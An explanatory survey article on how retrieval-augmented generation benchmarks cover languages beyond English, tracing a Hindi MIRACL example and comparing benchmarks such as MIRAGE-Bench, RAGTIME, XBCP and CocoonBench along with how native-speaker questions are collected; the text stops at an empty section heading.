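# Language coverage in benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation: English-only testing and what happens when more languages are added

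## What does a benchmark of retrieval-augmented generation measure, and where does language enter?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages. A language model on its own answers from what it retained in training, which may be out of date and will not include, for example, a company's internal files. Search supplies the missing text and gives the reader something to check the answer against. A RAG benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Most of these benchmarks are in English, and most of the research uses English too. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* that work on improving RAG used English questions and texts almost by default.

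### One Hindi question, from search to answer

MIRACL, a dataset of questions and Wikipedia passages in eighteen languages, includes a Hindi question about the date of India's Republic Day (गणतंत्र दिवस). Zhang, Thakur and colleagues hired native speakers to write questions and label passages for the dataset (*Making a MIRACL*, 2022). Hakari-Bench's *NanoMIRACL / hi*, a small sample of the Hindi part, includes the question and a passage that answers it.

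The system needs a collection of passages to search. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from a March 2022 copy of Hindi Wikipedia, splitting each article wherever its source text had a blank line, which gave 506,264 passages from 148,107 articles. The relevant passage, three sentences long, gives 26 January as the date of the yearly celebration and adds that India's constitution came into force on that day in 1950.

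The retriever has to find this passage among half a million others. The older kind of retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the question. "Republic" is written गणतंत्र in the question and गणतन्त्र in the passage. Both spellings are correct Hindi, but a program that compares characters treats them as different words. Unless someone has built Hindi spelling rules into it, the program misses the most useful match. The question's word for "date", तारीख, does not appear in the passage, which gives only the date itself.

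Dense retrievers can match a question to a passage even when the two share no words. A neural network turns the question into a list of numbers $h_q$ and each passage, separately, into a list $h_d$ of the same length, and the retriever ranks passages by the inner product $h_q^\top h_d$. Training raises this product for questions and passages that belong together. Because the passage lists don't depend on the question, the operator can compute all half million in advance, and a search takes a fraction of a second.

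The drawback is that the network never processes the question and passage together. A reranker takes the question and one candidate passage as a single input and returns a relevance score. This score tends to be a better estimate, but reranking is far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker only reorders the retriever's short list. The program then builds a prompt from the top few passages, the question and some instructions, for example to cite a passage for each statement and to say so if none of the passages contains the answer. If all goes well, the language model returns a Hindi sentence with the date 26 January and a citation of the right passage.

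### What can be scored

To score the search, someone must first label passages as relevant or not relevant to a given question. These labels are called relevance judgments. Zhang and colleagues had annotators judge about ten passages per question, taken from the top of a list that three retrieval models produced jointly. The labels make it possible to compute recall, the share of the relevant passages that the retriever returned within some cutoff, or nDCG, which gives more credit when relevant passages rank nearer the top.

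A passage judged relevant may still not answer the question. Another Hindi question in the sample is who the leader of the Congress party is. The passage judged relevant lists Nehru, Indira Gandhi, Rajiv Gandhi, Sonia Gandhi and several others who have led the party or held office for it, but does not state who leads it now.

Benchmarks with short reference answers usually check whether the reference text occurs in the reply. If the reference is the date "26 जनवरी", this check rejects "२६ जनवरी", the same date in Devanagari digits. Hindi Wikipedia is inconsistent about digits, and the sample's passage on radar writes the year 1940 as १९४०. Names cause the same problem more often. In an example from Chirkova and colleagues, the reference answer is "sofya kovalevskaya" and a model wrote "sofia kovalevskaia". Comparing whole words gives a score of zero. They therefore split each word of the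 reference into overlapping three-letter sequences and counted how many occur in the reply, in this case 9 of 13, or 69%. This method gives credit for variant spellings within one alphabet, but it would not help with the digits, because the two sets of numerals share no characters.

A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' output) has to grade longer answers. *RAGentA* (2025) uses a scale that follows the automatic grader of the LiveRAG competition. A response scores 2 if it is correct and contains nothing irrelevant, 1 if it is useful but includes harmless extra material, 0 if it gives no answer, and -1 if it misses the question altogether.

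*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) separates whether the cited passages support an answer from whether the answer is correct. If a model correctly answers "26 January" but cites a passage about Independence Day, a reader who follows the citation finds no support for the date. An answer can also be wrong but fully supported, as when a model copies a party leader's name from an outdated passage. *RAGentA* grades support as 1 when the passages back every part of the answer, 0 when they back some of it and -1 when they back none.

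Whether a model should abstain, or decline to answer, depends on the scoring rule. *ERA* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to abstain, sorts questions by whether the model already has the answer from training and whether the retrieved passages contain it. "I don't know" is the right reply only if the answer is in neither place. By that rule, a model given only passages about Independence Day should still answer "26 January", because it almost certainly learned the date in training. A benchmark that accepts only answers supported by the passages would mark the same reply as a failure, because the user asked for an answer with a source. Both rules are defensible, and they reward different models. On the *RAGentA* correctness scale, "I don't know" earns zero whether or not the passages contain the answer, so that score alone cannot distinguish sensible caution from a failure to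 use the passages.

Finally, a Hindi speaker wants an answer in Hindi. Chirkova and colleagues noticed that models sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages, and they used a language identification program to measure the correct language rate, the share of replies in the user's language. Such programs make many mistakes on short texts, so the researchers checked only replies longer than twenty characters, which would exclude a reply of just "26 जनवरी". There is little reason to measure any of this in an English-only benchmark.

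### Three retrieval settings, and oracle passages

So far, the question and the passages have both been in Hindi. This is same-language retrieval, the setting used in MIRACL and MIRAGE-Bench, a benchmark that ranks models in eighteen languages.

In cross-lingual retrieval, the passages are all in one language, which differs from the language of the question. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from news articles, includes a German question about how much Walmart and ALDI together gave to the victims of Hurricane Helene. The evidence is in two English articles, one on Walmart's commitment of $10 million and the other on ALDI's pledge of $1 million. The model has to add the two amounts and report the sum in German. The same mismatch occurs when a company's help desk has documentation only in English and foreign customers ask questions in their own languages.

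Mixed-language retrieval gives the model passages in several languages at once. Another of Liu and colleagues' German questions asks whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal of the 2024 Olympics earlier. Both did so on 27 July. A German article covers Lukas Märtens's win in the 400-metre freestyle, an English one places the American win in the last swimming race of that day, and neither article is enough alone. (Anyone who looks up *XRAG* should know that its vocabulary differs. Cross-lingual retrieval appears there as "monolingual retrieval", because the articles are all in one language, and mixed-language retrieval as "multilingual retrieval".)

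*XRAG* tests models without running a retriever. Each question comes with two supporting articles, which together contain the answer, and six distracting articles on the same topic, which do not. For the hurricane question, one of the distracting articles is about ALDI giving £2,000 to charities in Gloucestershire. Oracle passages are passages that humans have already judged and that the tester gives directly to the model. They let the tester measure answering separately from search, because every model gets the same evidence and a wrong answer cannot result from a failed search. Distracting articles add back some of the unhelpful results that a real search returns, and the tester controls how many.

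The alternative to testing with oracle passages is to run the whole pipeline and score the output, which is what a user would experience, but a bad result then has no clear cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends scoring retrieval and generation separately as well as jointly. It advises improving the reranking if the retriever finds the relevant passages but the answers lack support; if the answers are supported but unhelpful, the passages probably cover too little. The choice of test matters even more when comparing languages. A model can do well on Hindi oracle passages and still be of no use in a product whose retriever cannot find them. A test with oracle passages removes every disadvantage that a language has in search, so it will probably make languages look more equal than they are to users.

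### Where a change of language can alter the result

Language first makes a difference before any search, when text is split into tokens. Language models and dense retrievers process text as these tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary that a program compiled from training text. Languages that were rare in that text get fewer fragments, so their words break into more pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that the number of tokens per word is settled when the developer trains the model, and that users can lower it afterwards only by switching models.

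Newer tokenizers have greatly reduced the number of extra tokens Hindi needs. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that a Hindi text takes 4.78 times as many tokens as the same text in English with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.57 times as many with the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, and 1.14 times as many with Sarvam-1's. Where the price is per token, the Hindi text costs more by the same ratio. A prompt with a fixed number of tokens also holds only about a fifth as much Hindi as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, and nearly two thirds as much with GPT-4o's. With today's long prompts, the reduced room hardly matters for a handful of short Wikipedia passages, but the extra cost remains.

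The retriever's training data is likely the bigger handicap. A dense retriever learns from pairs of questions and matching passages, and *IndicRAGSuite* (Prasanjith, More and colleagues, 2025) puts the supply at millions of pairs in English but only thousands in Indian languages. The usual workaround is to take a network trained on many languages, train it for search on English pairs, and hope that the skill carries over. Zhang and colleagues did this with two of the three retrieval models that chose passages for MIRACL's annotators, so English training data influenced even which Hindi passages were judged. Such a retriever may lack ordinary knowledge of the language. For example, *Hindi-BEIR* (2024) includes the question "lata ko kaise saaph karen", which asks how to clean a creeper, but "Lata" is also a common woman's name. *All Languages Matter* (2026) describes a further bias in rerankers,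 which favor passages in English and in the language of the question over equally useful ones in other languages.

Collection size also differs by language, with 32.9 million English passages in MIRACL, about 65 times the Hindi number. A smaller collection has fewer answers to find, but also fewer near misses that the retriever could return by mistake, so a high retrieval score on a small Wikipedia does not necessarily mean the retriever is good.

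After the search, the quality of the reply depends on how well the model handles the language. The model has to understand the passages, follow the instructions and write fluently, and it may do one of these well but not the others. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines how replies switch from the intended language when the passages are in a different one. The instructions also vary between languages. When Chirkova and colleagues had speakers correct machine translations of their prompts, the speakers had to choose between formal and informal address, and found that some languages have no direct equivalent of "You are a helpful assistant".

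An LLM judge also needs to know the language well. Poor training data or a small document collection lowers the score by making the system worse, but a judge with weak Hindi changes the score without any change in the quality of the answer.

These handicaps add up in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few annotated datasets. The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource. Finnish has around five million speakers, yet its part of MIRACL has 1.9 million passages, nearly four times as many as Hindi's, even though the copy of Finnish Wikipedia is three years older. The category also has no sharp boundary. Hindi has far fewer resources than English but far more than most of the world's roughly seven thousand languages, the great majority of which appear in no benchmark of this kind.

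Someone choosing a system for Hindi speakers will often have only English scores to go by, and these may not predict how well each system performs in Hindi. If every system scores lower in Hindi by about the same amount, the English scores are too optimistic but still identify the best system. If some systems lose much more than others, the ranking can change, and a buyer who relies on the English scores could choose the wrong system.

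## Which benchmarks cover only English, and which cover more languages?

In 2024, few RAG benchmarks covered languages other than English. Thakur, Kazi and colleagues (2024) introduced *MIRAGE-BENCH*, which covers eighteen languages, by saying that earlier RAG evaluation had taken place "exclusively in English". A paragraph later, they list exceptions: RGB covers Chinese as well as English, the 2024 NeuCLIR track covers three languages, and Chirkova and colleagues had just tested thirteen.

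"Exclusively" is therefore slightly too strong. Thakur and colleagues describe the thirteen-language study as concurrent with their own, so it doesn't count as earlier work. In NeuCLIR, the documents are in Chinese, Persian or Russian, but the questions and reports are in English. That leaves RGB as the only earlier benchmark on their list that takes questions in a language other than English, namely Chinese.

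A benchmark that "covers four languages" may have either documents or questions in four languages. Many benchmarks since 2024 have added languages only to their documents.

### English only

Thakur and colleagues name ALCE, FreshLLMs, ClapNQ, HAGRID and CRAG as English-only benchmarks. They report that all five use English questions that require long answers, with texts from English Wikipedia, MS MARCO (a Microsoft dataset of search questions and web passages) or Natural Questions (a Google dataset of search questions with Wikipedia pages). Benchmarks throughout the field reuse the same few English resources, and anyone who builds a new English benchmark can start from existing questions and relevance judgments.

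The US standards institute NIST runs the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a set of search technology competitions called tracks. In each track, teams run their systems on a shared document collection and are scored by a common method. The TREC RAG Track started in 2024, with questions in English and texts from MS MARCO. Teams could enter the search stage alone, write answers from a fixed list of passages supplied by the organizers, or run a whole system.

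In the second year of the TREC Retrieval Augmented Generation track, the organizers replaced short questions with 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give an example that begins with the effect of sports on society and goes on to athletes' pay, inclusion, the business side and changes in equipment and training. Because writing such narratives by hand would have been cumbersome, the organizers used an automated process to expand clusters of related search questions into them. Two OpenAI models then split each narrative into at most ten simpler parts, and human annotators corrected the lists. A passage scores between 0 and 4 depending on how many of the parts it covers. The prompts, the sample passages and the sample answer are all in English. Using the same process in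 Yoruba would require a model that writes natural Yoruba and annotators who can recognize unnatural text.

The 2026 track moved to a much larger collection, which participants Irankhah and Ramachandran (2026) describe in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* as 553 million documents from the ClimbMix-400B corpus. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists four languages for a sister track, RAGTIME, but none for the RAG track, presumably because English was assumed.

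Tests of deep-research agents also use English by default. In these programs, a language model searches repeatedly, reads the results and decides what to look for next. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. BrowseComp-Plus uses the same kind of question but limits the search to a fixed set of checked English documents, so that different agents have the same evidence available.

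Costa-jussà (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, describes benchmarks for AI agents in general as "almost exclusively in English". She tested seven agents on a machine translation of one such benchmark, GAIA2, in ten languages. GAIA2 is not a RAG benchmark, since its agents plan and carry out tasks with many software tools besides search. All seven agents did worse in the other languages than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points on a measure that gives an agent three attempts at each task. The gap was no smaller for larger models. Some of the loss may come from the translation, which human experts validated only in part. In non-Latin scripts, the linguistic analysis found that the main failures were lost grammatical cues and added ambiguity, and machine translation can introduce both.

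### English questions, documents in other languages

NeuCLIR ran at TREC from 2022 to 2024, mainly as a search competition. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of news articles from 2016 to 2021, with about two million in Persian, three million in Chinese and nearly five million in Russian. In 2024 the track added a pilot task much closer to RAG, in which a system received a request in English and had to write an English report citing articles in one of the three languages.

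NIST's assessors developed the search topics in pairs. Two people who read different languages met online, thought of an event, person or place that the press in both languages would have covered, and searched each collection. They revised the topic if either of them found no relevant articles, or more than twenty, among the first twenty-five. This makes the topics comparable across languages, but it also selects for international news. A local dispute that only Iranian newspapers reported would probably not have become a topic, although that is the kind of story for which someone would most need Persian sources.

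RAGTIME took over the report task in 2025 and made it its main task. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of news articles from August 2021 to July 2024, with just over a million in each of four languages: Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Requests include some background on the person asking. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wants a report on theories about how the Inca built Machu Picchu. Both the request and the report are in English.

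Assessors read the articles, listed the facts that a good report should contain, and checked which of them each report included and properly supported with a citation. Even the best system covered less than a quarter of the facts on average. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is quickly becoming a solved problem, but this is hard to reconcile with their own human evaluation, in which assessors found no more than about 64% of any system's sentences fully supported.

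The RAGTIME collection holds the same number of articles in each language, but in the longer reports, eight of the nine groups that worked with all four languages (the organizers included) cited more English articles than articles in any other language. One group's reports cited on average 5.6 different English articles, 3.5 Chinese, 2.6 Arabic and 1.7 Russian. The citation counts alone don't show whether this was a bias toward English or whether the English press had more on the topics, which English-reading assessors had devised.

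For 2026, the RAGTIME organizers dropped the English-only version of the task and replaced Arabic with Spanish. Arabic had been in RAGTIME for one year.

The same arrangement now exists for deep-research agents. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces XBCP, which was built by having GPT-5.4 translate evidence documents from BrowseComp-Plus into eleven languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Some documents, all 830 questions and the expected answers stayed in English. One version of the test has all the evidence for a question in one language, while the other spreads the documents at random over the twelve languages.

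The strongest combination that Lu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a multilingual retriever, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly from the original documents, 48.8% from the scattered ones and 42.3% when each question's evidence was in one assigned language. That assigned language was sometimes English, so the loss on questions with translated evidence must be somewhat larger than the average loss. Lu and colleagues also tested three weaker agents with all the evidence supplied directly. Their losses were smaller, but they still scored 4 to 13 points lower than with English documents.

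XBCP is good evidence that English speakers get worse results from these agents when the sources are in other languages. It provides little evidence about whether a Zulu speaker could use the agents, because the test has no questions in Zulu and its Zulu documents are translations of English web pages.

### Questions in other languages

Chirkova and colleagues' study and the news benchmark XRAG both include questions in languages other than English. So does MIRAGE-Bench, which takes its questions and judged passages from MIRACL. Its questions come from native speakers of all eighteen languages, and the number per language ranges from 119 in Yoruba to 1,501 in Arabic.

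Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built *MMed-Bench-IR*, a medical benchmark for the search stage, in six languages because hospitals increasingly need to search in several languages while most medical evidence is in English. This is the reverse of RAGTIME, where the person asking uses English.

Researchers first extended the testing of web-searching agents beyond English by building separate tests in other languages. BrowseComp-ZH is in Chinese, K-BrowseComp is in Korean, and MARCA compares English with Portuguese. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CocoonBench* that none of these tests guarantees that an agent has to switch languages, which every task in their own benchmark requires.

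Zeng and colleagues start from Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, and look for chains of facts that pass through people or places with no English or Chinese name on record. One task leads to the town of Čelinac through a church with a usable name only in French and a person with a usable name only in Serbian. An agent that searches only in English, or only in French, should therefore get stuck. They also ran translated one-language searches for each task and discarded any task whose answer turned up. This check rules out easy shortcuts, though an agent might still find a shorter route on the live web.

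CocoonBench has 200 tasks, each with a prompt in English, in Chinese and in a third language that fits the task. There are 33 third languages, with about six tasks each on average, which is far too few to compare these languages. Of the ten recent models that Zeng and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% of its answers correct on average over the three prompts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%. Neither English nor Chinese was the best prompt language for all ten models, so English-speaking users don't always have an advantage when the evidence is in another language.

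The table gives the main features of all these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Questions | Texts | Stage tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, HAGRID, FreshLLMs, CRAG, ClapNQ | 2023–2025 | English | English | English Wikipedia, MS MARCO or Natural Questions | Long answers |
| TREC RAG | 2024 | English | English | MS MARCO | Search, answering, whole system |
| TREC RAG | 2025 | English | 105 narratives, generated from search questions | MS MARCO | As in 2024, plus relevance judging |
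| TREC RAG | 2026 | Presumably English | Definitions, lists, ambiguous requests | 553 million documents | Search, answering, whole system |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2025 | English | Hard web-research questions | Fixed, checked documents | Agents: search and answering |
| RGB | 2024 | English, Chinese | Both languages | Both languages | Answering |
| NeuCLIR (report pilot) | 2024 | English; Chinese, Persian, Russian | English requests | News in the other three | Whole system |
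| RAGTIME | 2025 | Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian | English requests by NIST assessors | News in all four | Search, whole system |
| RAGTIME | 2026 | Chinese, English, Russian, Spanish | English requests | News in all four | Search, whole system |
| Chirkova and colleagues | 2024 | 13 | Open-domain questions | Wikipedia | Search and answering |
| XRAG | 2025 | English, German and others | Built from news articles | Eight supplied articles per question | Answering |
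| MIRAGE-Bench | 2024 | 18 | Native speakers | Wikipedia in each language | Answering, with oracle passages |
| MMed-Bench-IR | 2026 | 6 | Medical questions | Medical texts | Search |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 2025 | Chinese | Chinese | Web | Agents: search and answering |
| K-BrowseComp | 2026 | Korean | Korean | Web | Agents: search and answering |
| MARCA | 2026 | English, Portuguese | Both languages | Web | Agents: search and answering |
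| XBCP | 2026 | 12 | English, from BrowseComp-Plus | English documents and machine translations | Agents: search and answering |
| CocoonBench | 2026 | English, Chinese and one of 33 others per task | Generated from Wikidata | Web | Agents: search and answering |

### Which languages get tested

Six of these benchmarks give a fair idea of the language coverage: RGB, NeuCLIR's report pilot, RAGTIME (both years together), MIRAGE-Bench, MARCA and XBCP. Together they include 21 languages. For each language, the next table shows how many benchmarks have documents in it and how many let users ask questions in it.

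| Language | Benchmarks with documents in it | Benchmarks with questions in it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 6 |
| Chinese | 5 | 2 |
| Russian, Spanish | 3 each | 1 each |
| Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba | 2 each | 1 each |
| Bengali, Finnish, Hindi, Indonesian, Telugu, Thai | 1 each | 1 each |
| Wolof, Zulu | 1 each | 0 |

Counting only the languages of the documents, as many benchmarks cover Chinese as English, and many languages appear twice. In the last column, however, every language except English, Chinese and Portuguese depends on MIRAGE-Bench, so a flaw in it would affect all the evidence the six benchmarks provide on questions in Hindi, Russian or Swahili. Including XRAG and the thirteen-language study would raise some of the counts (German would gain at least one), but mostly for languages that are already well covered.

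None of the six includes Urdu, Vietnamese, Turkish, Marathi or Tamil, each of which has roughly seventy million speakers or more. Finnish is included, although it has far fewer speakers. A few of the missing languages may be among CocoonBench's 33, but half a dozen tasks would be too few to help anyone choose a system.

### The Microsoft Research India audit

Multilingual testing of language models in general is much more extensive than multilingual testing of RAG, but it is uneven in a similar way. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India and IIT Gandhinagar audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026). Many of these benchmarks combine smaller datasets, 242 in all, and together they include 219 languages. Most of the tests involve tasks that require no search, such as translation, classifying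 the sentiment of a text or answering exam questions.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least nineteen datasets, but 82 of the 219 languages (37%) appear in only one benchmark, according to the April 2026 draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues. Fewer languages, 48 (22%), have only one dataset, because a benchmark can contain several. (The October version mistakenly gives the 48 languages as 37%.) If a language's only dataset is bad, there is no other dataset to check it against.

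It is hard to know how far these shares hold beyond the sample. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) surveys more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 alone, so 51 is a small selection. Some of the 82 languages surely have tests outside it. But a larger sample would also bring in more rare languages with a single test each, so the percentage might not fall much.

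For RAG, the differences between languages in which tasks are tested probably matter more than the number of languages covered. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into fifteen kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of fourteen kinds, while the 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest-resource group, translation and classification, including sentiment, make up more than half of the entries, where an entry is one language in one dataset.

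The April draft also reports separately on tests of search and of embeddings, the lists of numbers that dense retrievers use. These tests make up 9% of the entries for the best-resourced languages but only 1% for the lowest-resourced group, or about two of its 177 entries. Question answering makes up 6% of that group's entries, and reading comprehension 8%. A developer building a RAG system in one of these languages may therefore find some evidence on whether a model can read a passage, but almost none on whether a retriever can find it.

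Of all the pairings of a dataset with a language, 56% are translations from English, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Counted by dataset, 53% are original and 35% are translated. The shares differ because translation is the cheap way to cover many languages at once, so each translated dataset adds more pairings than an original one. The native share is lowest, at about 20%, for the least-resourced group of languages. Sub-Saharan Africa is a partial exception, with the highest native share of any region, because researchers created datasets specifically for African languages.

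Uppadhyay and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract these details from the benchmarks' papers, then checked the results by hand. Classifying a dataset as "partly adapted" or "translated" takes some judgment, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

### Why English dominates

Thakur and colleagues say benchmarks focus on English because data in other languages is scarce and uneven. That is true, but it covers several different problems.

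One difficulty in covering more languages is the human work it requires. In RAGTIME, checking whether an article supports a sentence requires a person who reads the article's language. Each assessor could read English and one of the other three languages, and had to rely on machine translation for a fourth language. Assessors also had to translate the useful facts into English so that a single person could decide what belonged in the report. Lawrie and colleagues needed 25,032 article checks but got only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work, so GPT-5 Mini did the rest. On a sample that humans had also judged, its precision and recall were both about 81%. The assessors had developed 61 requests for the main task, of which 34 were assessed.

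In NeuCLIR, the work of judging articles grows with each language. The 2024 news topics have on average 700 judged articles each in Chinese, 661 in Persian and 577 in Russian. Across all the topics that Lawrie and colleagues kept, that is about 120,000 judgments for one year's competition in three languages. The pair of assessors who write a topic can share it between languages, but its articles must be judged separately in each one. Some of the work is also wasted. Only 56 of 92 topics remained for Chinese, because judging a topic takes longer in some languages than in others and some topics had too many or too few relevant articles.

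A benchmark also needs enough text in each language. RAGTIME's organizers kept the languages balanced by sampling 915 news articles per language for every day of the three years. A language with fewer articles per day could not have been included on the same terms. Even when there is enough text, the software that sorts web pages by language can fail. Such a failure kept more than 3.4 million Russian articles, 765,000 Chinese and 317,000 Persian out of NeuCLIR's collection, and the organizers found it only in the third year. The Russian loss mattered least because they already had more Russian articles than they wanted.

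Lu and colleagues made up for the shortage of text by translating documents. Experts rated 200 documents in each of the eleven languages, and the average scores for accuracy, fluency and completeness were all above 4 out of 5. However, documents translated into Wolof don't reflect what people write about in Wolof.

Existing English resources also make new English resources easier to build. Many neural retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, which is in English, so NeuCLIR's organizers had to offer machine translations of it to teams that wanted to train in Chinese, Persian or Russian. RAGTIME offered its participants a search service that used a model trained on English to search all four languages. Makers of a new English benchmark can use existing retrievers and baselines, while those working in most other languages have to produce their own or borrow from English.

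Scoring is the last obstacle. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that word-matching metrics, mostly developed for English, work badly in languages where words have many forms or no standard spelling. They also cite earlier studies in which LLM judges often disagreed with human judges on text in other languages, especially low-resource ones. A benchmark's usual judge may not work once more languages are added, even if the answers stay in English. Lu and colleagues decided that the two models that graded BrowseComp-Plus were unsuitable for XBCP, and switched to GPT-5.4 with a new prompt.

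Lack of text is a plausible explanation for the gap in coverage of Wolof, but hardly of Turkish or Vietnamese, which have many news sites and sizeable Wikipedias. Those languages lack someone willing to pay for the questions and judgments. The gap is therefore easier to close than the term "low-resource" suggests, at least for the languages with the most speakers.

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have started to promise better multilingual evaluation. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, made at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, include one on "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". As Uppadhyay and colleagues quote it, the aim is for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". That wording doesn't specify a number of languages, a test or a date, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the commitment.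 A company could reasonably say it had strengthened its evaluations whether it published results in two more languages or fifty more.

Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed what developers published with 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual dataset for 35% of the releases, and they reported multilingual safety testing for only four. The researchers propose a standard card that would require developers to list their datasets by language, along with any signs that the test material had leaked into training. Unlike the New Delhi wording, the card would let outsiders see which languages a developer had skipped.

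The commitment might still do little to increase multilingual testing of RAG. The multilingual datasets that developers cite most often are INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, which test general knowledge, translation and mathematics, respectively. Each appears in only four of the 23 releases. A developer could meet the commitment as written by reporting all three in every available language, without testing whether its model can answer a Hindi question from Hindi passages.

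## How are questions from native speakers collected, and how do they differ from translated ones?

Researchers who want to test a model in Hindi can translate English questions, which is cheaper, or pay Hindi speakers to write their own. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit, 56% of the dataset-language pairings used questions translated from English. Speakers of each language wrote the questions in MIRAGE-Bench, following a procedure that Google researchers devised in 2020 for a dataset called TyDi QA and that other researchers have since extended.

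### Writing a question from a snippet

For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) wanted questions from people who were curious about the answer and didn't know it. They chose eleven languages that differ widely in grammar and writing, including Finnish, in which a typical noun has about 140 forms, and Thai, which rarely puts spaces between words. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in their own language and wrote a question that the snippet brought to mind but did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the article. In the researchers' example, someone who sees a snippet beginning "Apple is a fruit" asks what disease Steve Jobs died of.

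Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2023) lengthened the snippet to 100 words in *MIRACL*, the full account of that dataset. Annotators could skip a snippet that gave them no ideas for questions. They wrote questions in batches before seeing any search results. The researchers didn't tell them that the answers would have to come from Wikipedia, because knowing this might have led them to write easy questions.

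Questions collected from native speakers are worded naturally, but they are not a sample of what speakers of a language ask in daily life. Zhang and colleagues hired 31 annotators for eighteen languages, fewer than two per language on average, so the questions in a language may reflect the habits of one or two people. The English questions hint at how much this matters. Some come from TyDi QA and others are new, but both groups were written under nearly the same instructions. Yet 25% of the new questions ask "which", compared with 1 to 2% of the old ones, and 6% ask "when", compared with 20 to 26%.

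### Why the writer must not see the answer

A person who has just read the answer tends to reuse its words in the question. If the writer of the Hindi question about Republic Day had seen the passage, they would probably have copied its spelling of "republic", and a retriever that only matches words would have found the passage easily. People who don't know the answer also ask vaguer questions. Someone who asks what sugar is made from may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant, but a writer who can see the answer will usually make clear which one they mean.

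Clark and colleagues counted the words that each question shares with the text around its answer, leaving out the hundred most common words. They compared TyDi QA with XQuAD, a translation of part of SQuAD, which is an English reading test whose question writers could see the answer. In English, questions shared an average of 0.38 words with that text in TyDi QA and 1.52 in XQuAD. In Russian, the averages were 0.16 and 1.13. Some of the XQuAD overlap may come from the translators, who saw each English question and its passage together.

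Whether question writers have seen the answers can change which retriever looks best. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple word matching did well on datasets whose writers had seen the answers, while stronger models improved results on datasets whose writers had not. A RAG benchmark with questions written from the passages would therefore overstate how well keyword search works.

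Clark and colleagues also trained mBERT, a small multilingual model of the time, on 100,000 English questions from SQuAD and tested it on a simplified version of TyDi QA. It averaged 56.4 out of 100 in the languages other than English, against 79.0 for the same model trained on TyDi QA's own questions. They conclude that SQuAD-style questions have very limited value as training for TyDi QA. But the English scores were much closer, at 73.4 and 76.8, so most of the loss in the other languages probably came from training on English alone, and only a little from the style of the questions.

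### From a reading test to a search test

In TyDi QA, the model is given an article with each question and does not search for one itself. Clark and colleagues found the article by running a Google search restricted to Wikipedia in the question's language and taking the top result. Annotators marked the passage that answered the question and the shortest possible answer within it, or recorded that there was none. The model had to do the same.

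*Mr. TyDi* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) turned TyDi QA into a test of retrievers, which must search the whole of Wikipedia in the question's language. It dropped the questions without an answer and treated only the marked passages as relevant, which left about one relevant passage per question. A retriever therefore gets no credit for finding a good passage in a different article, as can happen with the question "Which is the largest marine animal?"

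For MIRACL, Zhang and colleagues had annotators label many more passages. Three retrievers each returned 1,000 candidates per question. One was BM25, a standard formula for word matching. The other two were the dense retrievers mDPR, which represents each passage as one list of numbers, and mColBERT, which uses several lists.

The researchers rescaled each retriever's scores to between 0 and 1, averaged them and gave the annotator the top ten passages to label as relevant or not relevant. For questions from Mr. TyDi, they mixed in the passages that best matched those previously labeled relevant, without telling the annotators which these were. Only one annotator labeled each passage. A batch of 1,000 labels took about four and a quarter hours on average, or about 15 seconds each.

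Zhang, Ma and colleagues predicted that fuller labels would change the scores but not the findings. In Mr. TyDi, BM25 beat mDPR by 0.32 to 0.17 on average. With MIRACL's labels, BM25 is still ahead on the same eleven languages, but only by about 0.44 to 0.40, so the two retrievers now look almost equally good. The labels account for only part of this change, because the two datasets use different measures and the mDPR tested on MIRACL was trained on different English data.

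MIRACL's labels are also incomplete. A newer retriever may find a relevant passage that none of the three older ones ranked near the top, and that passage counts as not relevant because no annotator has seen it.

### Checks, totals and discarded questions

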